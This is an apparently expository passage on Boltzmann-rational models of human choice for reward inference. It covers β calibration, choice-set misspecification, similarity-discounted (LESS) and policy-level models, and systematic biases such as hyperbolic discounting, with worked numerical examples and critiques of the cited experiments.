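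The starting probabilities, P₀, can represent habit. If the diner would order A nine times in ten from habit alone, then ordering it only eight times in ten suggests a preference for B. The log-odds of ordering A, ln 4, are the sum of ln 9 from habit and ln(4/9) from reward, so at β = 1 the reward for B is higher by 0.81. An observer would need evidence other than these ten choices to learn the strength of the habit, but the usual formula assumes there is no habit by making P₀ uniform.

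### Mistakes still to come

In a task with several steps, an action's value depends on what the person will do next, and someone who errs now will probably err later. Papers that use the term "Boltzmann rationality" differ on whether the person takes these later errors into account when choosing an action.

Ramachandran and Amir use the optimal Q-value in the formula. Their expert may choose a worse action at any step, but values each action as though every later choice will be optimal. At β = 1, an office worker who finds the café full walks back to the canteen 43% of the time, because staying for the sandwich is worth only 0.3 more. Yet the Q-value of 3.5 for setting out is calculated as if the worker always stays.

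Cundy and Filan use a self-consistent version in which the Q-values account for the person's later mistakes. Setting out for the café is then worth 3.43, and the worker crosses the park on 68% of days instead of 69%. They note that a self-consistent policy need not be unique, but this caused them no problems in practice.

Maximum causal entropy goes further. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed it for settings where relevant information arrives step by step, so that a person cannot act today on what they will learn tomorrow. The value of a state is then

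V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

and the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. This V equals the average Q-value under the person's own noisy choices plus 1/β times the entropy of those choices. So the person expects their own future noise and also counts it as a benefit. The full café is worth 2.55 to the worker, more than the sandwich (2) or the walk back (1.7), because there are two things to do there. Setting out has a Q-value of 3.63, and the worker crosses on 72% of days.

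An earlier approach, by Ziebart and colleagues, applies the formula once to whole trajectories, or complete paths through the task. Each trajectory has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With no chance events and no discounting, this agrees with maximum causal entropy. When chance plays a part, the approach can treat chance outcomes as something the person chooses. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain in a footnote to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that people cannot select a trajectory in advance, because they act on the outcomes they have seen.

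Applied literally to the lunch example, the trajectory version predicts that the worker crosses on 85% of days and finds a free table on 95% of those days, although the café has a free table only 75% of the time. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events doesn't correct the error, because the model then predicts a free table on 98% of crossings.

| Version | What it assumes about later steps | Worker crosses, at β = 1 |
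|---|---|---|
| Softmax over optimal Q-values | The person will make no more mistakes | 69% |
| Self-consistent softmax | The person will slip, and slips only cost | 68% |
| Maximum causal entropy | The person will be noisy, and values having several actions to choose from | 72% |
| Softmax over whole trajectories | The person selects a complete path, luck included | 85% |

The step-by-step versions give similar results here because at most one decision follows the first. Over a long task the entropy terms add up, and an observer who infers preferences using the wrong version may mistake places that offer many possible actions for places the person likes.

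Econometrics gives a reason to count noise as a benefit, which seems odd in a model of mistakes. Dynamic discrete choice, which goes back to John Rust's work in 1987, extends McFadden's model to sequences of decisions. In each period, the person sees a new Gumbel term for each action and takes the action with the highest total value. The person knows they will be able to respond to future terms in the same way, so they value a future decision at the expected value of its best option, which is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ) plus a constant. The worker values the full café at more than 2 because on some days the walk back will appeal more than the sandwich. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrive at the same choice probabilities and the same smoothed recursion for values.

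Rawat and Rust also describe a difference in purpose. Econometricians mostly want to predict how people would behave and fare under an untried policy. One study they discuss estimated Danish consumers' preferences about cars and calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. IRL researchers mostly want to train a machine from demonstrations. An economist who adds up welfare counts the random terms as part of what people want, while an engineer who hopes to outperform the demonstrator usually treats them as errors. Both use the same mathematics, so the equations cannot show whether a given person's random terms are preferences or errors.

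### Feedback as a choice

People reveal what they want in other ways than by performing a task. They compare two results, push a robot's arm aside, switch a machine off or give an instruction. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as Boltzmann-rational choices. Their method needs a set of options, C, from which the person chose, and a grounding function, ψ, that translates each option into robot behaviour whose reward one can evaluate. The probability of choosing option c is then

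P(c | R, C) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of ψ(c))

Consider a person who switches off a robot carrying coffee across a room. Nobody listed the person's options, but they could also have done nothing. Switching the robot off makes it stay where it is, while doing nothing lets it finish its route. If the reward for staying put is 2 higher than the reward for finishing, and β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person switches the robot off 88% of the time. After being switched off, the robot should therefore lower its estimate of the reward for what it was about to do, and so avoid the same mistake in the future.

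| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have performed | The behaviour itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
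| Instruction | Every instruction that suits the task | Any behaviour that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Hand-written reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environments |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past actions that would have led to it |

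Some inferences depend on the options that the person passed over. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Standing still therefore becomes a less likely reading when the model includes "Stand still" among the instructions the person could have given. Punishment works similarly. Experiments suggest that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a punishment indicates that the robot did worse than expected, not that its behaviour had a negative reward.

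Jeon and colleagues also treat the kind of feedback a person gives as a choice. If a person switches a robot off when they could have corrected its arm, that suggests a correction would not have been enough. Different kinds of feedback are also easy to combine. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, their likelihoods multiply, and each likelihood has its own option set and β.

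The options are often implicit, which is the weak point. If a person knew of only two paths, an observer who assumes they considered every possible path will misread the choice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their scheme makes the assumption explicit for each kind of feedback but includes no way to test it.

### Setting β

Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and others use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues place Ramachandran and Amir, and Jeon and colleagues, in the second group. A single value is hard to defend when one kind of feedback is much easier to give than another. For example, picking the better of two routes on a screen takes less skill than steering a robot along the best route.

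An observer can infer only the product of β and reward from behaviour, so measuring β requires already knowing the reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore give people a scoring rule to use as the reward, ask them for feedback based on it, and choose the β that makes that feedback most likely. If a diner is told that A is worth one point more than B and picks B two times in ten, the estimate of β is 1.39.

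They first tried this on simulated people in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward function gives each of four colours a value. They scaled the four values to a fixed overall size so that β had a definite meaning. They estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward function. They measured the result by regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to optimal behaviour and 1 if it leads to behaviour no better than random.

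When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implied, estimating β gave clearly lower regret than leaving it at 1, and did about as well as using the true value. When β = 1 was too low, the resulting behaviour was little worse. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when setting β.

Assuming too high a β is worse than assuming too low a β, which only makes the observer slow to learn. Suppose an observer thinks that the diner prefers either A or B by 1 unit of utility. The diner actually prefers A and has a β of 1, and so picks B 27% of the time. If the observer assumes β = 1, seeing the diner pick B once raises the odds that the diner prefers B by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the observer assumes β = 10, the same choice raises those odds by a factor of about 22,000.

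Ghosal and colleagues also support assuming a low β with a proposition that if a person chooses optimally, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes. But the proof leaves out the formula's denominator. When the denominator is included, a reward function that exaggerates the chosen option's advantage has a higher likelihood than the true one. The simulations are therefore better evidence for assuming a low β than the proposition is.

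Real people make systematic errors as well as random ones, so the simulations also included people with systematic errors. One group discounted the future too heavily, and another was swayed by the most intense moments of an experience. For demonstrators with both errors, regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with an estimated β, compared with 0.05 for an observer who knew exactly how they erred. A lower β apparently kept the observer from inferring too much from behaviour that the model could not explain.

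Using a β measured on known rewards made no difference for demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes or of bad ones, because the best-fitting β changed from one reward function to the next. When the bias was very strong, the Boltzmann formula did not come close to matching the behaviour under any reward function. Even a good fit does not guarantee that an observer can infer the reward. Extremely short-sighted demonstrators matched the formula well, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so the observer could learn little from their behaviour about which reward was correct.

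The study with real people had seven participants, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known reward functions. The researchers used four of the functions to estimate each person's β for each kind of feedback, then inferred the fifth. They deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding if the participant did nothing. Estimating β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not detectably from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to optimal. The largest gain came when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

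That result matters for the order in which a system should ask for feedback. Jeon and colleagues had found in simulations that demonstrations taught most at the start and comparisons were better for later refinement, but they treated each piece of feedback as a strict constraint, as if β were infinite. Ghosal and colleagues also found that demonstrations taught more when people were highly rational, but comparisons taught more when people were not, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback. A careless demonstrator can take any of a great many uninformative paths, while a well-chosen comparison leaves only two options.

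All these estimates of β come from people following a scoring rule set by someone else. Ghosal and colleagues say it is still an open question how to estimate β without such a rule. They mention averaging over possible rewards as an alternative, but this would again require a prior to fix the scale. It is also uncertain whether people are as careful about points in a game as they are about their food or safety.

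### A separate β for each feature

Describing each person with one number still assumes that people attend equally to everything that matters to them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, drop that assumption. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets it pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot may then infer that the laptop doesn't matter.

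Their model describes a trajectory τ by features φᵢ, such as its distance from the laptop, with reward weights θᵢ, and gives each feature its own βᵢ:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, so the scale of each weight is ambiguous. This is more harmful than the ambiguity of reward scale under a single β, because the trade-offs between features are now unknown. With a single β, an error of scale multiplies every weight by the same number and preserves those trade-offs. If βᵢ is near 0, every value of θᵢ predicts the same demonstrations, so indifference to the laptop produces the same behaviour as inattention to it.

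Merker and colleagues respond by collecting different data. Features that a person controls carefully should vary little across demonstrations, so the robot compares each feature's variation with that produced by simulated demonstrators who do or do not pursue it. The robot then names an uncertain feature and requests more demonstrations in which the person focuses on it. When fitting the reward, it gives the named feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the opposite for the other features. These β values come from tuning on simulated feedback, so the method doesn't measure anyone's attention directly.

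Twelve people tested the requests on a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations raised the true reward of the behaviour it learned by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test trajectories. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The differences were statistically clear but small, even though the robot always named the right feature. The participants also knew beforehand that all four features mattered, so the experiment tested whether a reminder helps people who care about the laptop. It did not test whether the robot can recognise someone who doesn't.

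## Similar options, wrong option sets and repeated mistakes

Giving each feature its own β changes how closely choices follow value, but not the rest of the Boltzmann formula. An observer using the formula still assumes that the options are unrelated to one another, that it knows which options the person had, and that errors are independent from one choice to the next. Each of these assumptions can lead the observer to infer the wrong reward, and researchers have proposed a fix for each.

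### The second bus

Suppose a commuter likes travelling to work by car exactly as much as by bus. Boltzmann rationality gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical to the first except that it is blue instead of red, and the commuter doesn't care about colour. Boltzmann rationality now gives each of the three equally good options a probability of 1/3, so it predicts that the commuter will drive less often, even though the new bus is no better than the old one.

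The formula makes this prediction because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means a new option cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones. The car and the red bus started out equally likely, so they must stay that way, and the blue bus takes its share equally from both. The economist Gerard Debreu objected to this property in 1960, a year after Luce published his axiom. A real commuter would more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

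McFadden's derivation of the formula adds an independent random term to the value of each option, so two buses get two chances to beat the car. But if the commuter's liking for the bus varies with the weather, it varies equally for both buses. They should then share one random term, and adding the second bus would not change the probability that the commuter takes the car.

An observer who infers values from choices makes the same error in reverse. If the commuter drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time, the log-odds of the car against the red bus are ln(0.5 / 0.25) = ln 2, so the car appears to be worth ln 2 / β more than either bus, or 0.69 at β = 1. With buses in ten colours, the apparent gap would be ln 10 / β, or 2.3 at β = 1. The commuter's tastes are the same in both cases, and more observations would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

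### Discounting similar paths

An engineer who knew that colour was irrelevant could list the buses as one option. It is harder to do this for movements. A person guiding a robot arm past an obstacle can choose from a continuum of paths, many of them nearly the same, and there may be far more of them on one side than on the other. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, therefore divide each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

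P(ξ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a path, s measures how similar two paths are, and the sum runs over every available path ξ′, including ξ itself. In the commuter example, s is 1 between the two buses and 0 between a bus and the car. The sum is then 1 for the car and 2 for each bus, so the car gets a probability of 1/2 and each bus gets 1/4. If s between the buses were 0.5 instead, the car would get 0.43 and each bus 0.29.

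In LESS, the similarity of two paths depends on the distance between their features, such as their length or how close they come to an obstacle. A bandwidth sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth based on how the available paths cluster, not on people's judgements of which paths are alike, so the method could group paths that people regard as quite different.

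In the first test of LESS, 77 people recruited online each chose one route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. Forty saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 saw two more good routes on the right. Given the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. In fact, 41% did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

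This evidence is weaker than it appears from the p-values. The test treats the 47.5% as exact, but it is an estimate from 40 people. With that uncertainty included, the difference from the Boltzmann prediction is borderline significant. Each participant also chose only once, so the study shows how choices vary between people but not whether one person's repeated choices follow the same pattern.

How much an observer learns about rewards from each demonstration depends on which of the two models it uses. A path in a crowded region has many near-copies in the Boltzmann denominator, so a Boltzmann observer learns too little from it, and too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations, each model recovered the reward better than the other when it had generated the demonstrations. The case for LESS therefore depends on whether it describes people better than the Boltzmann model does.

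Bobu and colleagues also had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug in three tasks, such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. The observer can't consider every possible path, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths, and a different sample may give a different answer. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model from a single demonstration with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not with 300 or 1,000. When the observer pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could not show which model's answers were right.

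### Options the person never had

Both formulas need a list of alternatives, and the observer's list may differ from the person's. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone who takes a taxi across a city after considering only that or walking. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might have been fastest, but the person didn't think of it. An observer who assumes the person considered and rejected the bicycle may conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

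*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) classifies how the two lists can differ when the person's choice is on both. These cases are harder than those in which the choice is missing from the learner's list, because then the learner can tell that its list is wrong and switch to a safe default behaviour. The letter in each class name shows whether the person had access to the best option on either list, and the number shows how the lists overlap.

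| Class | Learner's list, compared with the person's | Best option | Learner's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some options out | On both lists | Tends to be too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options | On both lists | Tends to be too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | On both lists | Tends to be too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | Only on the learner's list | Tends to be too low | 0.228 |
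| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Only on the learner's list | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The figures come from simulations with 24 cases per class. A simulated person took the best path on their own list across a grid containing lava, and the learner used its own list to infer a reward from that path. Regret is the reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list, so a negative value means the wrong list happened to help.

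The median regret was zero in every class because the mistaken belief usually led to the same behaviour as the correct one. The A classes did almost no harm on average. B3 was severe, with a worst-case regret of 24.7, although that one case accounts for half of the class's total regret.

B3 is dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst option on the observer's list. Suppose a commuter wants a short journey and knows two routes, which take 50 and 60 minutes. She takes the first. The observer initially thinks it equally likely that every ten minutes of travel lowers her reward by 1 unit or raises it by 1 unit, and sets β to 1. With the correct list, her choice raises the probability that she likes short journeys to 73%. Now suppose the observer's list omits the 60-minute route and includes two shortcuts she has never heard of, which take 20 and 30 minutes. She seems to have chosen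 the longest journey available, so the observer becomes 96% sure that she likes long journeys. Adding the 60-minute route to this list turns the example into a B2 case, but the observer is still 88% sure that she likes long journeys.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that wrong lists cause no regret on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either list, and each pair of lists must be as likely to occur with the roles reversed. Losses in some cases are then cancelled by gains in the reversed cases, though any single mismatch can still cause regret. Real mismatches tend not to balance, because a person's limits remove some options much more often than others. In one simulation modelled on a human habit, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal and so missed a better path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The regret was 0.666.

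### Long lists or short ones

Since some mismatch is likely, it matters which way the learner errs. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright but cannot help spilling some. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

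They compare the learner's worst cases when the person always picks the best available option. If the learner's list contains only options the person had, the chosen one is still the best of them under the true reward, so the learner never rules that reward out. At worst, the list contains only the chosen option, and the learner learns nothing. If the list also includes options the person did not have, one of them may be better than the chosen option, and the learner can then become certain of a wrong reward.

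The two papers also reach different results about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too long a list of options makes the learner overconfident, whereas in Freedman and colleagues' simulations too short a list did. The difference may come from β, which the proof assumes is infinite. At a finite β, extra options that resemble the chosen one weaken the evidence. Suppose an observer with β = 1 thinks the car and the bus are equally likely to be the better option, by a margin of 1. After seeing the commuter drive, the observer puts the probability that the car is better at 0.73, but at only 0.67 if the observer's list wrongly contains a second, identical car.

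For people with real limits, Jonnavittula and Losey's advice seems the better of the two. Lengthening the list will often add options the person could not take, and if one of these is the best on the list, the result is B2 rather than A2. Mean regret was 0.228 in B2, compared with 0.04 for the short lists of A1, though these averages are rough because there were so few cases.

People who are teaching a robot avoid bad options, so waiting for them to demonstrate every option would take too long. If someone can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead construct a short list of options from each demonstration. It includes versions with small random errors, versions with fewer joystick commands, and versions in which the commands change less. The person could probably have made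 any of these movements with less skill or effort. If these movements spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the learner infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

Ten students tested the method by teaching a robot arm three tasks with a joystick that prevented them from showing what they wanted. The method estimated the true reward more accurately than Bayesian IRL with a full list, and its behaviour had lower regret. It also did better than a version that added only the random errors. These tasks suited the method because every participant was trying to do better than the controls allowed. If someone deliberately tilted a cup to pour from it, clumsier versions could make the tilt look like a failed attempt to keep the cup level.

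### The same mistake again

In the Boltzmann model, earlier actions also have no effect on the prediction once the reward and the present state are fixed. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the person wants a short walk, the model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day. But people tend to repeat an action when they return to the same situation, whether from habit, bias or limited thought.

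Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of to single actions or paths. The probability that a person follows policy π is

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the expected total reward of following π, and P₀ is a starting distribution over policies. A person, in effect, draws one policy and keeps to it. The observer doesn't know which policy that is, but each action is evidence about it, so Bayes' rule lets the observer predict later actions better. In their main experiments, P₀ favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

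A version with two routes shows how quickly the prediction adapts. Suppose route B is worth 2 more than route A on each walk, β is 1, and J is the average value of one walk. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives route A a probability of 12% every morning, whatever happened before. The policy distribution, with the P₀ that Laidlaw and Dragan use, gives it 20% at first, 71% after one walk along route A, and 93% after four.

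In larger tasks, the set of policies is too big to handle directly, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list gives a different policy, and the training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. They then generate 50,000 policies, record one run of each, and train a second network on these runs to predict the next action from the actions so far. The method requires a known reward function but no human data.

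They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, in three kitchens. Each recording lasts about three minutes, or 1,200 steps, with six possible actions at each step. The score was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly among six actions scores ln 6, about 1.79. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution scored close to behaviour cloning, which learns to copy people's actions directly and had been trained on other recordings from the same kitchens.

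Two details weaken the contrast. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. With those steps removed, the Boltzmann model did better, though still worse than the other two. Laidlaw and Dragan also set β to 10 for both models because lower values left the simulated players earning almost nothing, and did not fit it to the human data. A fitted Boltzmann model could not have done worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it, because β = 0 is random guessing.

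They also trained artificial partners to play alongside each model of a human. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens. Giving a partner a memory of what the human had done made little difference, although adapting to a person's habits was supposed to be the advantage. These tests used a program trained on recordings in place of a real person. Earlier work had found that scores with this kind of stand-in correlate well with scores with real people. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared stand-ins with real Overcooked players and found that the stand-ins did not cover the full range of human behaviour.

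A later experiment supports the diagnosis, though it did not test the policy distribution as a repair. *AssistanceZero* (2025) compared eight models of how five people built houses in the game Minecraft. When people built alone, a model close to Boltzmann rationality had a cross-entropy of 12.23, which is like giving the person's actual move a probability of about one in 200,000. It also finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. The best behaviour-cloning model scored 1.89. A model that combined cloning with planning for reward scored 1.98 and built at about the human pace. Cloning predicted people better when it could use their earlier actions as well as the present state, which is expected if people repeat themselves.

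Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments all used a known reward, so they tested prediction and collaboration but not reward inference. They expect a model that predicts people better to give better inferences too, but leave this to future work. In the two-route example, suppose the observer doesn't know which route the person prefers and thinks it equally likely that either is better by 2. After four walks along route A, the odds that the person prefers A are nearly 3,000 to 1 under the ordinary Boltzmann model, but about 6 to 1 under the policy distribution. Further walks can't raise the policy distribution's odds above e², or about 7.4 to 1, because a single habit could account for all of them. If the person prefers B and takes A from habit, an observer using the policy distribution still concludes that A is more likely to be preferred, but with much less confidence than one using the ordinary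 Boltzmann model.

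## Models of systematic human error

The policy distribution lets an observer expect a person to repeat an action, but it does not explain why the person took that action. Someone who keeps walking the longer route to work may wrongly believe it is shorter, or they may be tempted by a bakery on the way despite resolving every morning to ignore it. An observer who knows the cause can include it in the decision model. They start with the computation an optimal person would perform, change the part that the bias affects, and use the result to compute the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

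### Changing one term of the Bellman equation

The optimal person's computation is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state, V(s), through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a, the person adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state s′, averages this sum over the possible next states, and takes the action with the highest average. V can be computed by starting with a guess and repeatedly applying the right side of the equation until the values converge.

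*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) modifies each term of this equation to produce a family of biases, with a parameter for the strength of each bias. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann-weighted average of the actions' values introduces noise and gives the self-consistent form of Boltzmann rationality.

Changing the transition probabilities gives a person who misjudges what their actions will lead to. For the illusion of control, a tendency to overestimate one's influence over chance events, the person replaces each probability P(s′) with

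P(s′)ⁿ / Σ P(s″)ⁿ

where the sum runs over all possible next states s″. As n grows, the person comes to treat the likeliest outcome as certain. With n = 2, the office worker who has a 75% chance of a free café table believes the chance is 90%. But if the true chance were 25%, the same worker would believe it was 10%. The formula therefore describes overconfidence in the likeliest outcome, which need not be the outcome the person wants.

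Optimism and pessimism depend on how good the outcome is:

believed P(s′) ∝ P(s′) × exp(ω × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

A positive ω inflates the perceived probability of good outcomes, and a negative ω inflates that of bad ones. With ω = −0.5, the worker believes the café has only a 33% chance of having a free table.

For loss aversion, Chan and colleagues pass every reward through a function inspired by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory:

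f(r) = ln(1 + r) if r is positive or zero, and −c × ln(1 + |r|) if r is negative

The parameter c sets how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. The logarithm shrinks large rewards more than small ones. Even at c = 1, when losses and gains of equal size count equally, the worker prefers the canteen, because the logarithm shrinks the gain from a table meal more than the loss from the walk.

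To model people who judge an experience by its most intense moment, Chan and colleagues replace the sum of present and future value with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′). At α = 1 the person maximises the expected peak reward. Lowering the discount factor γ, or limiting how many steps ahead the person looks, makes the modelled person short-sighted.

Each of these changes can be applied to the lunch example, in which a canteen meal is worth 3, a table meal 6, a sandwich 2 and a walk −1.

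| Term changed | Bias | Value of setting out for the café | Value of the canteen | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.50 | 2.70 | Crosses the park |
| Maximum | Noise, β = 1 | 3.43 | 2.70 | Crosses on 68% of days |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control, n = 2 | 4.04 | 2.70 | Crosses, too sure of a table |
| Transition probabilities | Pessimism, ω = −0.5 | 1.99 | 2.70 | Stays |
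| Rewards | Loss aversion, c = 2 | 0.17 | 1.25 | Stays |
| Sum over time | Attention to peaks, α = 1 | 5.25 | 3.00 | Crosses, and walks back if the café is full |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness, γ = 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.20 | Stays |

The pessimistic, loss-averse and short-sighted workers all stay in the canteen. An observer who assumed perfect optimality and knew the other rewards would conclude that each values a canteen meal at about 4.05 or more, although its true value is 3. If the observer instead knew how pessimistic the first worker was, they would conclude only that the meal is worth at least about 2.2, which is less precise but true.

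Except for noise, the biases in the catalogue distort how the worker evaluates actions, but the worker still always chooses the action they judge best. A single mistake that the bias doesn't explain could then rule out the true reward, as it does under perfect optimality. Researchers who fit these models to behaviour therefore usually add Boltzmann noise as well.

### Hyperbolic discounting

A low γ makes a person impatient but not inconsistent. Suppose someone can choose between a reward of 6 on day 5 and a reward of 10 on day 7. With a constant γ, the later reward is worth 10γ²/6 times as much as the earlier one whatever day it is, so anyone who plans to wait will still want to wait when day 5 arrives.

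People often change their minds in such cases. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this by letting value fall steeply over short delays and gently over long ones:

value = r / (1 + k × delay)

Let k be 1. On day 0, the earlier reward is worth 6 / (1 + 5) = 1.00 and the later one 10 / (1 + 7) = 1.25, so the person plans to wait. On day 5, the earlier reward is available immediately and worth 6, while the later one is two days away and worth 10 / (1 + 2) = 3.33, so the person takes the 6. The two rewards are worth the same on day 3, and the earlier one is worth more after that.

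Chan and colleagues include a version of hyperbolic discounting that fits into the Bellman equation because it divides by 1 + k × V(s′) and doesn't need to track the delay. This version cannot produce this reversal, because a day of waiting turns a value V into V / (1 + kV), which increases with V. Whichever reward is ahead on day 5 was therefore already ahead on day 0. A model of people who abandon their plans has to record how far away each reward is from the moment of planning.

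It also has to specify whether people foresee their own change of mind. A naive person expects to stick to today's plan, while a sophisticated person knows they won't. If nothing can be done before day 5, both take the 6. Suppose instead that on day 0 they can pay 0.1 to give up the earlier reward. The sophisticated person pays, since 1.25 − 0.1 is more than the 1.00 they would otherwise get. The naive person sees no reason to pay for something they expect to do anyway. To an observer who assumes constant discounting, the sophisticated person's payment looks like a waste, although it is good evidence that they want the 10.

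### Inferring tastes and biases together

A person's discount rate and foresight, like their tastes, cannot be observed directly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer all three together. Their motivating example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

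In their model, the value of an action at delay d is

U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of the next action at delay d + 1

where U is the undiscounted reward. The naive person predicts the next action as though their later self will also count delays from today. The sophisticated person predicts that the later self will start counting again from zero, which is what both types in fact do. Both choose with Boltzmann noise. A person in this model consists of a utility function, a set of beliefs about the world, a type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting), a discount parameter k and a noise level. Evans and colleagues put a uniform prior on each component and use Bayes' rule on the whole combination.

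They apply the model to simple maps with restaurants. In one, Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Preferring the café doesn't explain this path well, because she stopped for doughnuts, and neither does preferring doughnuts, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. The model infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop.

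In a second map, Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there, thinking it was open. The inferred taste for noodles then depends on the inferred belief. If she thought the shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her route gives no information about whether she does.

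In one example, a person takes three walks and ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, and a higher probability if the prior allows less noise. The same model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and can explain the trip to the café only as noise.

Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same walks to see whether such inferences are reasonable. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a taste for the café and learned that the walker knew the map. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They most often mentioned false beliefs, preferences between the restaurants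 and temptation, the same three properties that the model scored highest. Both the people and the model ranked temptation below the other two, which suggests that a time-inconsistent explanation needs supporting evidence to be more plausible than simpler ones.

In the third experiment, 54% of 50 people thought that the walker who had chosen doughnuts twice preferred the café. Evans and colleagues take this as agreement with the model's 0.59. They give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but if each person answered once, the margin should be about 14, which makes the result consistent with an even split. An even split would still count against the rule that people prefer what they choose most often, since that rule predicts a preference for doughnuts. But the walkers were invented, so the experiments show only how people explain such behaviour, not whether the explanations are right. Evans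 and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

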